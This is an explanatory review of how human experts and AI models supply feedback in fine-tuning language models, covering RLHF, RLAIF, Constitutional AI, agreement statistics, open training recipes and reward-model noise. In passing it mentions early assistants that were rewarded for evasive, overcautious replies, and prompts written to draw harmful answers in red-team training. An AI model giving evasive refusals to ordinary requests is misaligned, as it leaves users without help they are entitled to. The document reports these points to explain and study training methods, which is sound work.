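# Expert Human Feedback in Fine-Tuning AI Models and Judging Hard Cases

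## How human judgement enters the training and testing of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it, using much smaller amounts of purpose-made data to adjust it so that it answers questions usefully and safely. People have contributed to most of this second phase. They write example answers for the model to imitate, pick the better of two answers, draw up grading criteria and test the finished product. This work is usually called human feedback, and the people paid to do it are called annotators.

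Much of this human judgement requires no special training, but for questions in medicine, law or mathematics, developers also hire experts, meaning people with professional training or practice in the field they judge. Experts are scarce and expensive, and AI models can now do much of the same work for a tiny fraction of the price. How much developers still need experts, and for what, is an open question. A lot of money depends on the answer, because an industry has developed to supply them.

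### One medical question, from raw text to final test

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, so a good answer advises against it and sends the person to a pharmacist or doctor for an alternative. A very good answer adds a warning many laypeople would not think of, that a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin can be a sign of bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care.

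The model first encounters such matters in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next fragment of text across web pages, books and forums. Nobody grades anything at this stage, so human judgement enters only through what people happened to write, including both good and bad advice. The training data also includes any text written by other AI models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it half the time. A model fresh from pretraining might answer the warfarin question sensibly, recommend two ibuprofen as a forum post might, or reply with another question.

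In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example answers, together known as instruction data, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. A physician could write the warfarin answer, including the emergency warning, but in practice a stronger AI model often writes such answers. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook on the subject, Nathan Lambert judges that AI-written data has "largely won" at this step, although it became reliable enough only with GPT-4-class models (OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023). Researchers used to worry that models trained on model-written text would lose variety with each generation. Lambert considers this worry outdated, provided that developers filter the text and mix in human data. However, answers from a stronger model cannot give a developer's best model knowledge that no model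 yet has.

Preference labels come next. The model writes two answers to the same question and an annotator marks the better one. If both answers advise against ibuprofen but only the longer one mentions the emergency, a layperson may well choose the shorter, calmer answer, while a physician would choose the one with the warning. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, for both people and AI models. But the label only compares the two answers. If both recommend ibuprofen, the annotator still picks one, and the label doesn't show whether the chosen answer is safe.

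A developer can also ask an AI model which of the two answers is better. A human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while an AI label costs less than one cent, according to Lambert's lecture. The developer uses either kind of label to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good the labellers would consider an answer.

Developers then use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. No person reads these answers. The physician's judgement affects this step only as far as the reward model learned it from the labels, and if the labellers never rewarded the emergency warning, this step has no obvious way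 to restore it. Developers can also skip the reward model and have an AI model score each answer directly, sometimes against a rubric, a list of checkable criteria written by an expert or an AI model.

Collecting preference labels, training a reward model on them and then applying reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation, developed by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers still have to decide who labels the pairs.

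The last stage is evaluation, in which the finished model answers a set of test questions and a physician or an AI grader (a language model that scores answers) judges the results. AI graders make this cheap, but someone has to check that their scores reflect the real quality of the answers, and Lambert still sees a need for human judgements there. Developers still pay for human judgements. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but does not give their numbers or qualifications. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models.

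### AI feedback in place of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with an AI model making the judgements. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm, so they wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten short principles and used it in two stages.

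In the first stage, the researchers gave the model prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer against a principle, and rewrote it, often several times with a different principle each time. The final versions became instruction data. In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices replaced human preference labels for harm, and the rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF. Crowdworkers who compared the results found the new assistant at least as harmless as one trained on human harm labels.

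The model still learned to be helpful from human labels. Crowdworkers had written many of the provocative prompts, and they also judged the outcome. The researchers told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. In earlier work, Anthropic's annotators had rewarded evasive replies, which the researchers had come to see as a fault. So the researchers had changed the standard for judging answers as well as the assistant.

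The division of labour is similar today. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a detailed document that also gives the reasons behind them. People wrote the document, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic's Claude models use it to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers.

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it could not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made that comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one version of a small model with human preference labels and another with labels from a much larger Google model. AI labellers tend to favour an answer because of its position in the pair, so the researchers showed the labeller each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human raters then judged the trained models.

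The raters preferred the AI-feedback model to the SFT starting point 71% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts, and the human-feedback model 73% of the time. The figures for helpful dialogue were 63% and 64%. When the two feedback models were compared directly, the raters preferred the AI-feedback model 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue, neither of which was significantly different from an even split. They rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting point. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

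This is a strong early result for automation, and for these tasks later work has not overturned it. The AI labels for summaries agreed with the human labels 78% of the time, while human annotators agree with one another 73–77% of the time on that dataset. But Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, so the comparison may favour the AI. Agreement also depended heavily on the labeller's ability, falling to 62.7% with the smallest model in the family. The AI matched ordinary annotators, who were judging Reddit summaries and chat. Lee and colleagues believed that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, but they did not test this.

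Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported more mixed results in *RLTHF*, where they had GPT-4o label two public datasets and trained models on the labels. On summaries, AI labels did almost as well as human ones, with the trained models beating the SFT starting point 59.2% of the time with AI labels and 60.2% with human labels. On dialogue, AI labels brought no gain (49.2%), while human labels did (55.7%). To find the pairs that GPT-4o had probably mislabelled, the researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and picked out the pairs where its scores didn't support the label. They replaced the labels on those pairs, 6–7% of the total, with human ones. The resulting models beat both the all-AI and the all-human versions, at 58.1% on dialogue and 62.3% on summaries. Some of that gain came from discarding noisy labels, and an AI grader compared the models' outputs.

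Lambert's lecture passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but does not remove the bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, makes the same point formally. It describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does, so any bias in the AI goes straight into the training objective.

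The rule overestimates people, though, because a human label is a measurement and can be a poor one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistencies are biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Measuring whether judges agree

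Comparisons of experts, ordinary annotators and AI graders mostly rely on how often they agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two judges who ignore the answers will still agree often.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

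κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians grade the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each accepts 80, and their verdicts match on 80 of the 100. If they had judged at random at those rates, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone gives 68% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Had each physician accepted only half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. For verdicts on a scale, researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

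The intraclass correlation (ICC) serves a similar purpose when raters give numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or leftover noise. If the ICC is 1, the raters are interchangeable, and if it is 0, you can't learn anything about an answer from its score.

Macro-F1 treats one judge as the reference and asks how well the other sorts items into each category. For a single category, precision is the share of items the judge put there that belong there, recall is the share of items belonging there that the judge found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. In the example the physicians both accept 70 answers, both reject 10 and split on the other 20.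 With one of them as the reference, F1 is 0.875 for "acceptable" and 0.5 for "unacceptable". Compare a useless grader that accepts everything:

| Measure against the first physician | Second physician | Grader that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

In medicine the rare category is usually the one that matters, and percentage agreement alone would not tell these two graders apart.

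An AI grader's agreement with people is best compared with how well people agree among themselves, since no fixed score marks a grader as good enough. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users dispute their claims, the AI grader agreed with an expert at a kappa of only 0.52 on one label. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.54 on the same label, which suggests that the grader's low agreement was mostly due to the label being hard to apply.

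The choice of people matters at least as much. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers chatbot replies to people in distress. Two experts reached kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on its three scales, while pairs of laypeople reached ICCs of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The AI graders agreed with the experts' average at between 0.63 and 0.72. An average is steadier than either expert alone, so these figures do not mean that the AI graders outdid the experts on the hardest scale. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives a similar result for summarisation, the task on which Lee and colleagues found AI level with ordinary annotators. Two AI graders agreed with experts on coherence, consistency and relevance much better than crowd workers did. On consistency, the crowd scored −0.35 on alpha, another chance-corrected measure, on which a negative score is worse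 than chance. One of the AI graders scored 0.65. On fluency, both the AI graders and the crowd did worse than chance. An AI grader that matches crowd workers may therefore still agree poorly with experts.

Expert judgements are less reliable on difficult items, however. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether several AI models agreed on how to classify them. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but 60% of the time where the models split. Disagreement among AI models is therefore an easy way to find the items worth an expert's time, but one expert's verdict on such an item is an unreliable standard for marking answers right or wrong.

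### Four claims, and three jobs under one name

Mercor's undated explainer *What is RLHF & how does it work?* makes the case for experts plainly. It grants that direct preference optimisation, RLAIF and Constitutional AI save money and labour, but argues that human expertise is still necessary for the initial instruction data, for evaluating hard cases, and in any field where errors have real consequences. It also calls feedback quality "the variable", claiming that two models with identical architectures and similar pretraining can differ noticeably because of who evaluated the training data and how carefully.

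Mercor sells expert labour, and the page that makes these claims also invites developers to buy expert feedback and specialists to sign up to provide it. The claims may still be true, but they need independent evidence. The experiments Mercor cites for the value of human preferences compare models trained on those preferences with models trained without them, so they cannot show whether expert feedback is better than anyone else's.

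The claims are also hard to test as they stand because "expert feedback" covers three jobs. The first is producing a good answer, as the physician does when writing the warfarin reply. The second is picking the better of two answers. The third is setting the standard, for example by deciding that a reply without the emergency warning fails however accurate the rest is. An AI model might take over any of these jobs without the others. Lee and colleagues automated the choice between answers. Constitutional AI automated that choice and much of the production, but the people who wrote its principles still set the standard.

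The term "hard case" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean an item that laypeople and AI graders get wrong and experts get right, or one on which competent experts disagree. Hiring an expert settles the first kind, but the second requires someone to decide the standard.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have the authority to decide how a system should behave. The first role calls for people who will judge as the designers would. The second calls for knowledge, which gives experts an obvious advantage. On Coyne's account, the authority required for the third comes from being a representative sample of the public, and a medical degree does not confer it. A physician is well qualified to judge whether ibuprofen is dangerous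 with warfarin, but the physician's view of how blunt a chatbot should be with a frightened patient has less claim to be final.

This also limits what agreement statistics can show. High agreement is a good sign when annotators are all trying to match one standard, whether it is set by the designers or by the facts. Coyne argues that it is not a good sign when annotators represent a public that really is divided, because a kappa near 1 would then more likely mean that the developer had recruited the wrong people.

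To refute the claim that expert data is necessary in a given field, it is enough to have one sound experiment in which AI-made data does as well as expert-made data. Testing the claim about feedback quality requires keeping the base model (the model before the training step in question) and the training method the same and changing only the feedback. Xu and colleagues came close to this design. With one starting model and one method, changing only the labels raised the win rate on dialogue from 49.2% to 58.1%, so feedback quality can make a real difference. However, their human labels came from ordinary annotators, so the experiment could not show whether experts would have raised the win rate further.

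## Who writes the example answers in open training recipes

Mercor's first claim is about instruction data. Most leading developers do not disclose who wrote theirs, but a few teams publish the data or a full list of its sources, so anyone can count how many of the answers people wrote.

### Contractors, curators and the model's own answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for a training set of some 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT. It chose the contractors with a screening test rather than by profession, so a question about warfarin would have gone to a careful generalist.

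A year later, researchers led from Meta argued that a model needs very few examples if they are good. For *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a large Llama model on just 1,000 examples, taking about three quarters of them from forums and how-to sites and writing most of the rest themselves. *LIMA* became the standard evidence for quality over quantity, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still cites it for the rule that 1,000 curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. But people had mostly selected *LIMA*'s answers from existing text rather than writing them for training. The larger dataset in the comparison was also weak, because a GPT-3-era OpenAI model had written its 52,000 answers. *LIMA* therefore could not show how answers carefully selected by people compare with answers written by a good AI model.

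By contrast, Meta stopped collecting handwritten answers for Llama 2, also from 2023, after 27,540 examples. Its researchers had found that the fine-tuned model's answers often rivalled those written by annotators, so they moved the annotation effort to preference labels. They did not compare the model's answers with answers from specialists.

### What the published datasets contain

Tülu 3, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, still drew a sizeable share of its training examples from human work. About 12% of its roughly 940,000 examples came from No Robots, OpenAssistant and Aya, three collections in which paid annotators or volunteers wrote the answers. Another tenth or so came from reworking older academic datasets that people had labelled. AI models wrote nearly all the other answers and many of the questions. For variety, the team gave a model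 short descriptions of invented people and prompted it to write a problem that each might pose. Tülu 3 outperformed Meta's fine-tuned versions of the same Llama 3.1 base models.

A later family of models from the same institute, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), includes a "Think" model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It needs examples with long written reasoning, which people rarely produce. The instruction data for the 7-billion-parameter version contains 2.27 million examples:

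| Material | Examples | Who wrote the answers | Main check on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 752,997 | QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | Discarded if incomplete |
| Code | 669,354 | Mostly QwQ-32B | Tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for the largest source |
| Exact instructions | 358,915 | QwQ-32B | A program tests each constraint |
| Mixed problems from a public AI-written set | 104,569 | AI models | Verified by the set's makers |
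| Other languages and tables | 103,578 | DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model | General filters |
| Science | 99,269 | Mostly QwQ-32B | Regenerated if incomplete |
| Chat | 89,854 | DeepSeek R1 | General filters |
| Safety | 89,642 | DeepSeek R1 | General filters |

The only other material is 290 examples about the model's own identity. OpenAssistant and Aya appear here again, but the team kept only their questions and replaced the volunteers' answers with new ones from DeepSeek R1. The maths set repeats each question up to 16 times with different answers, so its 753,000 examples cover roughly 47,000 questions.

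Some human answers remain in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that replies without extended reasoning, but at most 9% of the 2.15 million examples come from collections with human-made answers. The team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. An advantage of model-written data is that a developer can regenerate the whole set when a better model becomes available.

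People still made most of the other decisions and set the standard, but those people were the developers themselves. The *Olmo 3* developers chose the sources and designed filters for unfinished reasoning, repetition and unclear licences. In trials, they added one kind of data at a time to a base of 100,000 examples. Adding examples of exact instructions raised an instruction-following score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0, and somebody had to decide whether that was a good trade. Before choosing which model to release, the developers also asked the candidates a series of informal questions, which they call "vibe tests".

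A newer recipe uses even less human writing. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, at Amazon on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. They commissioned no new human annotation. They name the AI models that wrote many of the answers, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. People mainly checked for contamination, meaning test questions that have leaked into the training data. Software flagged possible leaks, and the researchers reviewed the doubtful ones. They dismissed 11,874 matches with one coding benchmark as false alarms and removed 4,187 examples in all.

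The result bears on Mercor's claim that feedback quality explains why models with the same architecture differ. Rufus-Air, the vendor's GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 share the same base model, but they score 76.9, 33.6 and 29.3 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Mercor is right that such models can differ enormously, but Rufus-Air, the best of the three, used no new human feedback. Chang and colleagues also added seven stages of reinforcement learning, so the example answers cannot explain the whole difference. Straight after supervised fine-tuning, their model beat the vendor's release on competition maths (90.8 against 84.2 on the 2025 problems) and trailed it on graduate-level science (68.2 against 73.9). The finished model led on every reported benchmark except creative writing, where it scored 53.0 against 60.3.

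These recipes show that a developer can build a competitive general model with few or no human-written answers. They don't show whether expert-written answers would work better, since nobody trained a matching model on them. The teams may also have chosen public datasets partly because they are free. And the benchmarks mostly test maths, code, tool use and following instructions, so a good score is weak evidence that a model gives good advice on warfarin.

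### A stronger writer or a stronger judge

When AI models write the example answers, the choice of model matters a lot. Many open models of 2023 learned first from answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. They improved after the second step, and developers credited the AI feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), suspected that any use of GPT-4 might have helped as much, since it had been used only in the second step.

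To find out, the researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each prompt came with an answer from GPT-3.5, and the researchers had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the GPT-3.5 answers. The second was supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 answers to 10% of the prompts, followed by direct preference optimisation on the other 90%, with GPT-4 or Claude as the critic that picked the better answer. The third was supervised fine-tuning on the critic's own answers.

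The researchers tried not to put AI feedback at a disadvantage. They used most of the prompts for it because example answers beyond the first 10% had brought little improvement. They built each preference pair from one answer by the teacher (the model that wrote the examples) and one by the model in training, which worked better than the usual pairing of two answers from the model in training. The critic that supplied the preferences also graded each trained model, comparing its answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Using the same critic for both ought to favour models trained on its preferences.

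AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitation of GPT-3.5 for most base models, though the smallest Llama gained much less. But imitating GPT-4 without any feedback did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first step, its feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude both wrote the answers and gave the feedback. In a follow-up on one Mistral model, full reinforcement learning from AI feedback added at most 3.4 points and direct preference optimisation 14.4, while imitating GPT-4 added about 20. The researchers attributed the very low reinforcement learning result partly to their limited computing budget.

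They illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 answers of known quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A student that learned from accurate comparisons of its own answers improved, but stayed well below one that copied the teacher, because it had hardly ever produced an excellent answer to learn from. Similarly, if a model's answers about warfarin never mention the emergency warning, it can learn to include the warning from an example answer but not from comparisons of its own answers.

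GPT-4 graded models that had learned to imitate it, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. The repeat with Claude has the same problem, because Claude graded models that had learned to imitate Claude. Still, changing only who wrote the example answers made a large difference, which is good evidence that the quality of those answers can matter more than a later round of feedback.

But every writer in the comparison was an AI model, so the experiment shows that better answers make a better model, not who should write them. A physician whose answers were better than GPT-4's would presumably help for the same reason, and one who wrote hurried, terse answers would do harm. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback. They suggest that people who write answers in bulk may lack the incentive or knowledge to write very good ones, yet still recognise a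 good answer. That would explain why human preference labels improve so much on human-written examples. Hiring experts supplies the knowledge but not necessarily the time or incentive, and a pilot that fine-tuned a model on clinicians' own answers failed, as the section on ClinAlign describes.

Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers can also stop helping. *Olmo 3* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 after supervised fine-tuning. When its developers trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger model that averages 83.2, its score fell to 64.5. They suspect that these answers were worse than the ones the model had already learned from. But the same answers were useful for comparison. The developers paired each with an answer from a tiny model, Qwen3 0.6B, and trained their model to prefer the larger model's answer, which raised the score to 72.9.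 They assumed that the larger model had answered better, so no person or AI model judged the pairs.

So preference training beat imitation here, the reverse of what Sharma and colleagues found. This is probably because the model had already learned most of what the available teachers could offer. A developer in that position needs a different training signal or better-written example answers. Experts could write those answers, although none of these experiments tested this.

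### The human data underneath

A defender of expert labour can object that a recipe with "no new human annotation" still depends on earlier human work, through the models that write its data. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 learned from text that people wrote, and GPT-4 also learned from annotators whom OpenAI paid.

*FineInstructions* (2026) shows how directly example answers can depend on existing human writing. Its pipeline turns real users' questions into templates and matches them to documents from pretraining data. AI models do the matching and extract the answers from the documents, so nobody has to write new answers, and the resulting question-and-answer pairs are mostly in human wording.

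Teacher models also pass on unwanted content. Olmo 3's filters removed mentions of other AI developers and Chinese political values that appeared in the teachers' reasoning. If a teacher confidently repeated a medical error, the student model could learn it too, and none of the recipe's filters would reliably catch it, though an expert reviewer might.

However, the objection does not establish Mercor's claim. People once supplied the knowledge, but a developer may not need to pay experts to supply it again. A student can learn from a medical textbook without hiring any of the generations of clinicians whose work it depends on. The objection also does not support using experts in particular, since InstructGPT's contractors were generalists and much pretraining text comes from people whose knowledge nobody checked.

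Some of the improvement comes from automatic testing rather than human answers. For its largest set of code examples, the Olmo team had QwQ-32B answer each problem up to 16 times and kept only the answers whose code passed automatic tests. Because of this filtering, the answers it kept should be better than QwQ-32B's average. The method works wherever a program can check the result, which includes much of maths, but no program can check whether a reply about warfarin is safe.

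The objection is strongest for knowledge that no teacher model has, such as a newly discovered drug interaction or a good practice that clinicians rarely write down. Someone who knows it has to put it into words, but not necessarily as example answers, since a model can also learn from a published article. Nobody can say how well these recipes would work without the expert writing that went into the closed teacher models, because the amount is unknown.

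### Learning which annotators to trust

Developers who do use human labels find that their quality varies widely. In WikiAttack, a public dataset, 4,048 crowd workers marked whether comments on Wikipedia were personal attacks. Their agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every worker's labels equal weight. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns each annotator's reliability during fine-tuning, using only the labels and a record of who gave each one.

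REALM treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(annotator *i* gives label *y*) = βᵢ × P(model predicts *y*) + (1 − βᵢ) ÷ K

Here K is the number of possible labels and βᵢ is the annotator's reliability, between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the formula relies entirely on the model's prediction, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and at β = 0 it treats the label as a pure guess. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. An annotator whose labels fit the pattern the model is learning ends up with a high β, and one whose labels look random ends up with a low β.

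Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of four painkillers is safest with warfarin. The model gives the right option, paracetamol, a probability of only 0.1, and an annotator chooses it. If the annotator's β is 0.9, the label has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.115. The model's prediction contributes 0.09 of this, or 78%, so the label has 78% of the effect on the model that it would have in ordinary fine-tuning. If β is 0.1, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.235. The model's prediction contributes only 0.01 of this, so the label has about 4% of its ordinary effect, because under the formula the annotator most likely chose the answer by luck.

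The researchers tested this on three datasets labeled by real crowd workers of very uneven quality. REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on WikiAttack with one label per comment, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%, compared with 96.3% when training on the reference labels. Majority voting could do worse than training on all the raw labels (66.6% against 70.8% on a similar dataset about toxic comments), since unreliable workers can outvote reliable ones. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

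These gains are probably larger than a developer would see, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the most and least accurate annotators. In further tests with simulated annotators, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, by 5.0 points on average. But the unreliable annotators in those tests were right only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The largest model had 780 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The method also needs a fixed list of possible labels, so it cannot be used on written answers, which make up most instruction data.

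The researchers use "expertise" to mean agreement with the correct label, whatever the annotator's training. That could help a developer find good annotators without relying on credentials. In one simulated test with two answer options, two of the three annotators were wrong 90% of the time, and REALM still gave the third the highest reliability. Presumably the base model was already more likely to choose the right answers. If the model made the same mistake as the majority, the same formula could give a lower reliability to the one physician who was right.

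## Reward models trained on labels of different quality

Mercor's boldest claim is that models with the same architecture differ because of the quality of the feedback used to train them. Reward models are a good way to test this, because a developer can train copies of one model on different sets of preference labels and see how often each copy picks the better of two answers. Two teams did this in 2025. One hired people with degrees or work experience and banned them from using AI. The other used fewer than 20 annotators and gave them search engines and AI models.

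### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each answer a score *r*, and the formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If a share *p* of the labels favours A, the difference that fits best is

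r_A − r_B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer the warfarin answer that includes the emergency warning. The right difference is then ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. Now suppose the annotators are tired and record the wrong choice, at random, 20% of the time. The share of labels favouring the better answer falls to

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the model learns a difference of ln(0.74 ÷ 0.26), or about 1.05, less than half of what it should be.

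If errors are random and fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better answer still scores higher given enough labels, so a developer can make up for the errors by collecting more. A majority vote among five of these unreliable labels picks the answer with the warning about 89% of the time, nearly as often as one careful judge does.

Random labeling errors shrink the largest score differences the most. If every careful judge would reject an answer that recommends ibuprofen, the correct difference has no upper limit. With 20% of labels flipped, the model can't learn a difference above ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), about 1.39. It would score a dangerous answer only moderately below a safe one, and a pleasant tone might then make up much of the gap.

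Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias that the annotators share. Suppose 70% of laypeople prefer the reply without the warning because it sounds calmer. The model learns a reward difference of about 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer, whether it has a hundred labels or a million. Majority voting increases the error, since a majority of five laypeople chooses the wrong answer 84% of the time. Agreement statistics don't reveal the bias either, because the annotators mostly agree with one another. Experts ought to help most with this kind of error, when they know something the whole pool does not.

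In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on crowdworkers' early harmlessness labels and tested it on choices made by real chatbot users. It agreed with the users only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Random mistakes in fewer than half of the labels could not explain this, so the labels probably differed systematically from the users' preferences. A likely reason is that annotators in Anthropic's early work had rewarded evasive replies, which users tend to dislike.

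### Specialists for science, code and languages

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 40,476 comparisons for the chip maker Nvidia, using questions people had asked chatbots and answers from 17 AI models. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in any other language they judged. The requirements were less strict for general questions, which made up almost half the total.

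Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and each gave a short reason. They could search the web but not consult a language model. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. They dropped the pair if even those three were far apart, or if anyone had found both answers invalid.

The finished dataset has very high agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly because this cleaning had already removed the outlying judgements. It also removed many of the cases on which competent judges differ. Annotators were instructed to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so nobody would have judged the warfarin question, and the dataset can't be used to test Mercor's claim about fields where errors do serious harm.

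Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on two benchmarks. RM-Bench mostly tests whether a model prefers a correct answer to one containing an error, sometimes just a single changed word. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. They report scores of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 70.1% and 64.3% for the previous leaders.

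The reward models in these comparisons differed in more than their training labels. The earlier leaders had 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, while the new reward models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion. The two record scores also came from different reward models, one trained only on the multilingual labels and the other only on the general, science and code labels.

The researchers also trained the same starting model on older data, including HelpSteer2-Preference, which was Nvidia's previous dataset, and Skywork-Preference, which mixes existing human and AI labels.

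| Labels used to train the reward model | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| New: general, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| New: general only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| New: science only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| New: code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| New: all four groups | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
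| Skywork-Preference | about 80,000 | 73.6% | 64.9% |

When the starting model is the same, the best new result is about five points ahead of the best older one on each benchmark, which is about half the headline lead. That is still a real difference, but some of it may come from newer questions or a larger dataset rather than from the annotators' qualifications.

The starting model can matter far more than this. The researchers also built reward models that write a critique before giving a score. In one test with the labels kept fixed, replacing Llama 3.3 with a smaller model derived from it and trained for reasoning raised the JudgeBench score from 53.4% to 75.1%.

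The rows for single groups come closest to testing whether credentials matter. A reward model trained on about 4,900 comparisons by science graduates scored roughly the same as one trained on 18,600 by the general pool. On RM-Bench's maths questions, they scored 79.9% and 79.8%. This could mean that a graduate's label is worth several ordinary ones, or that a reward model doesn't need 18,600 comparisons to reach that level. The two groups also judged different questions, which could have affected the scores.

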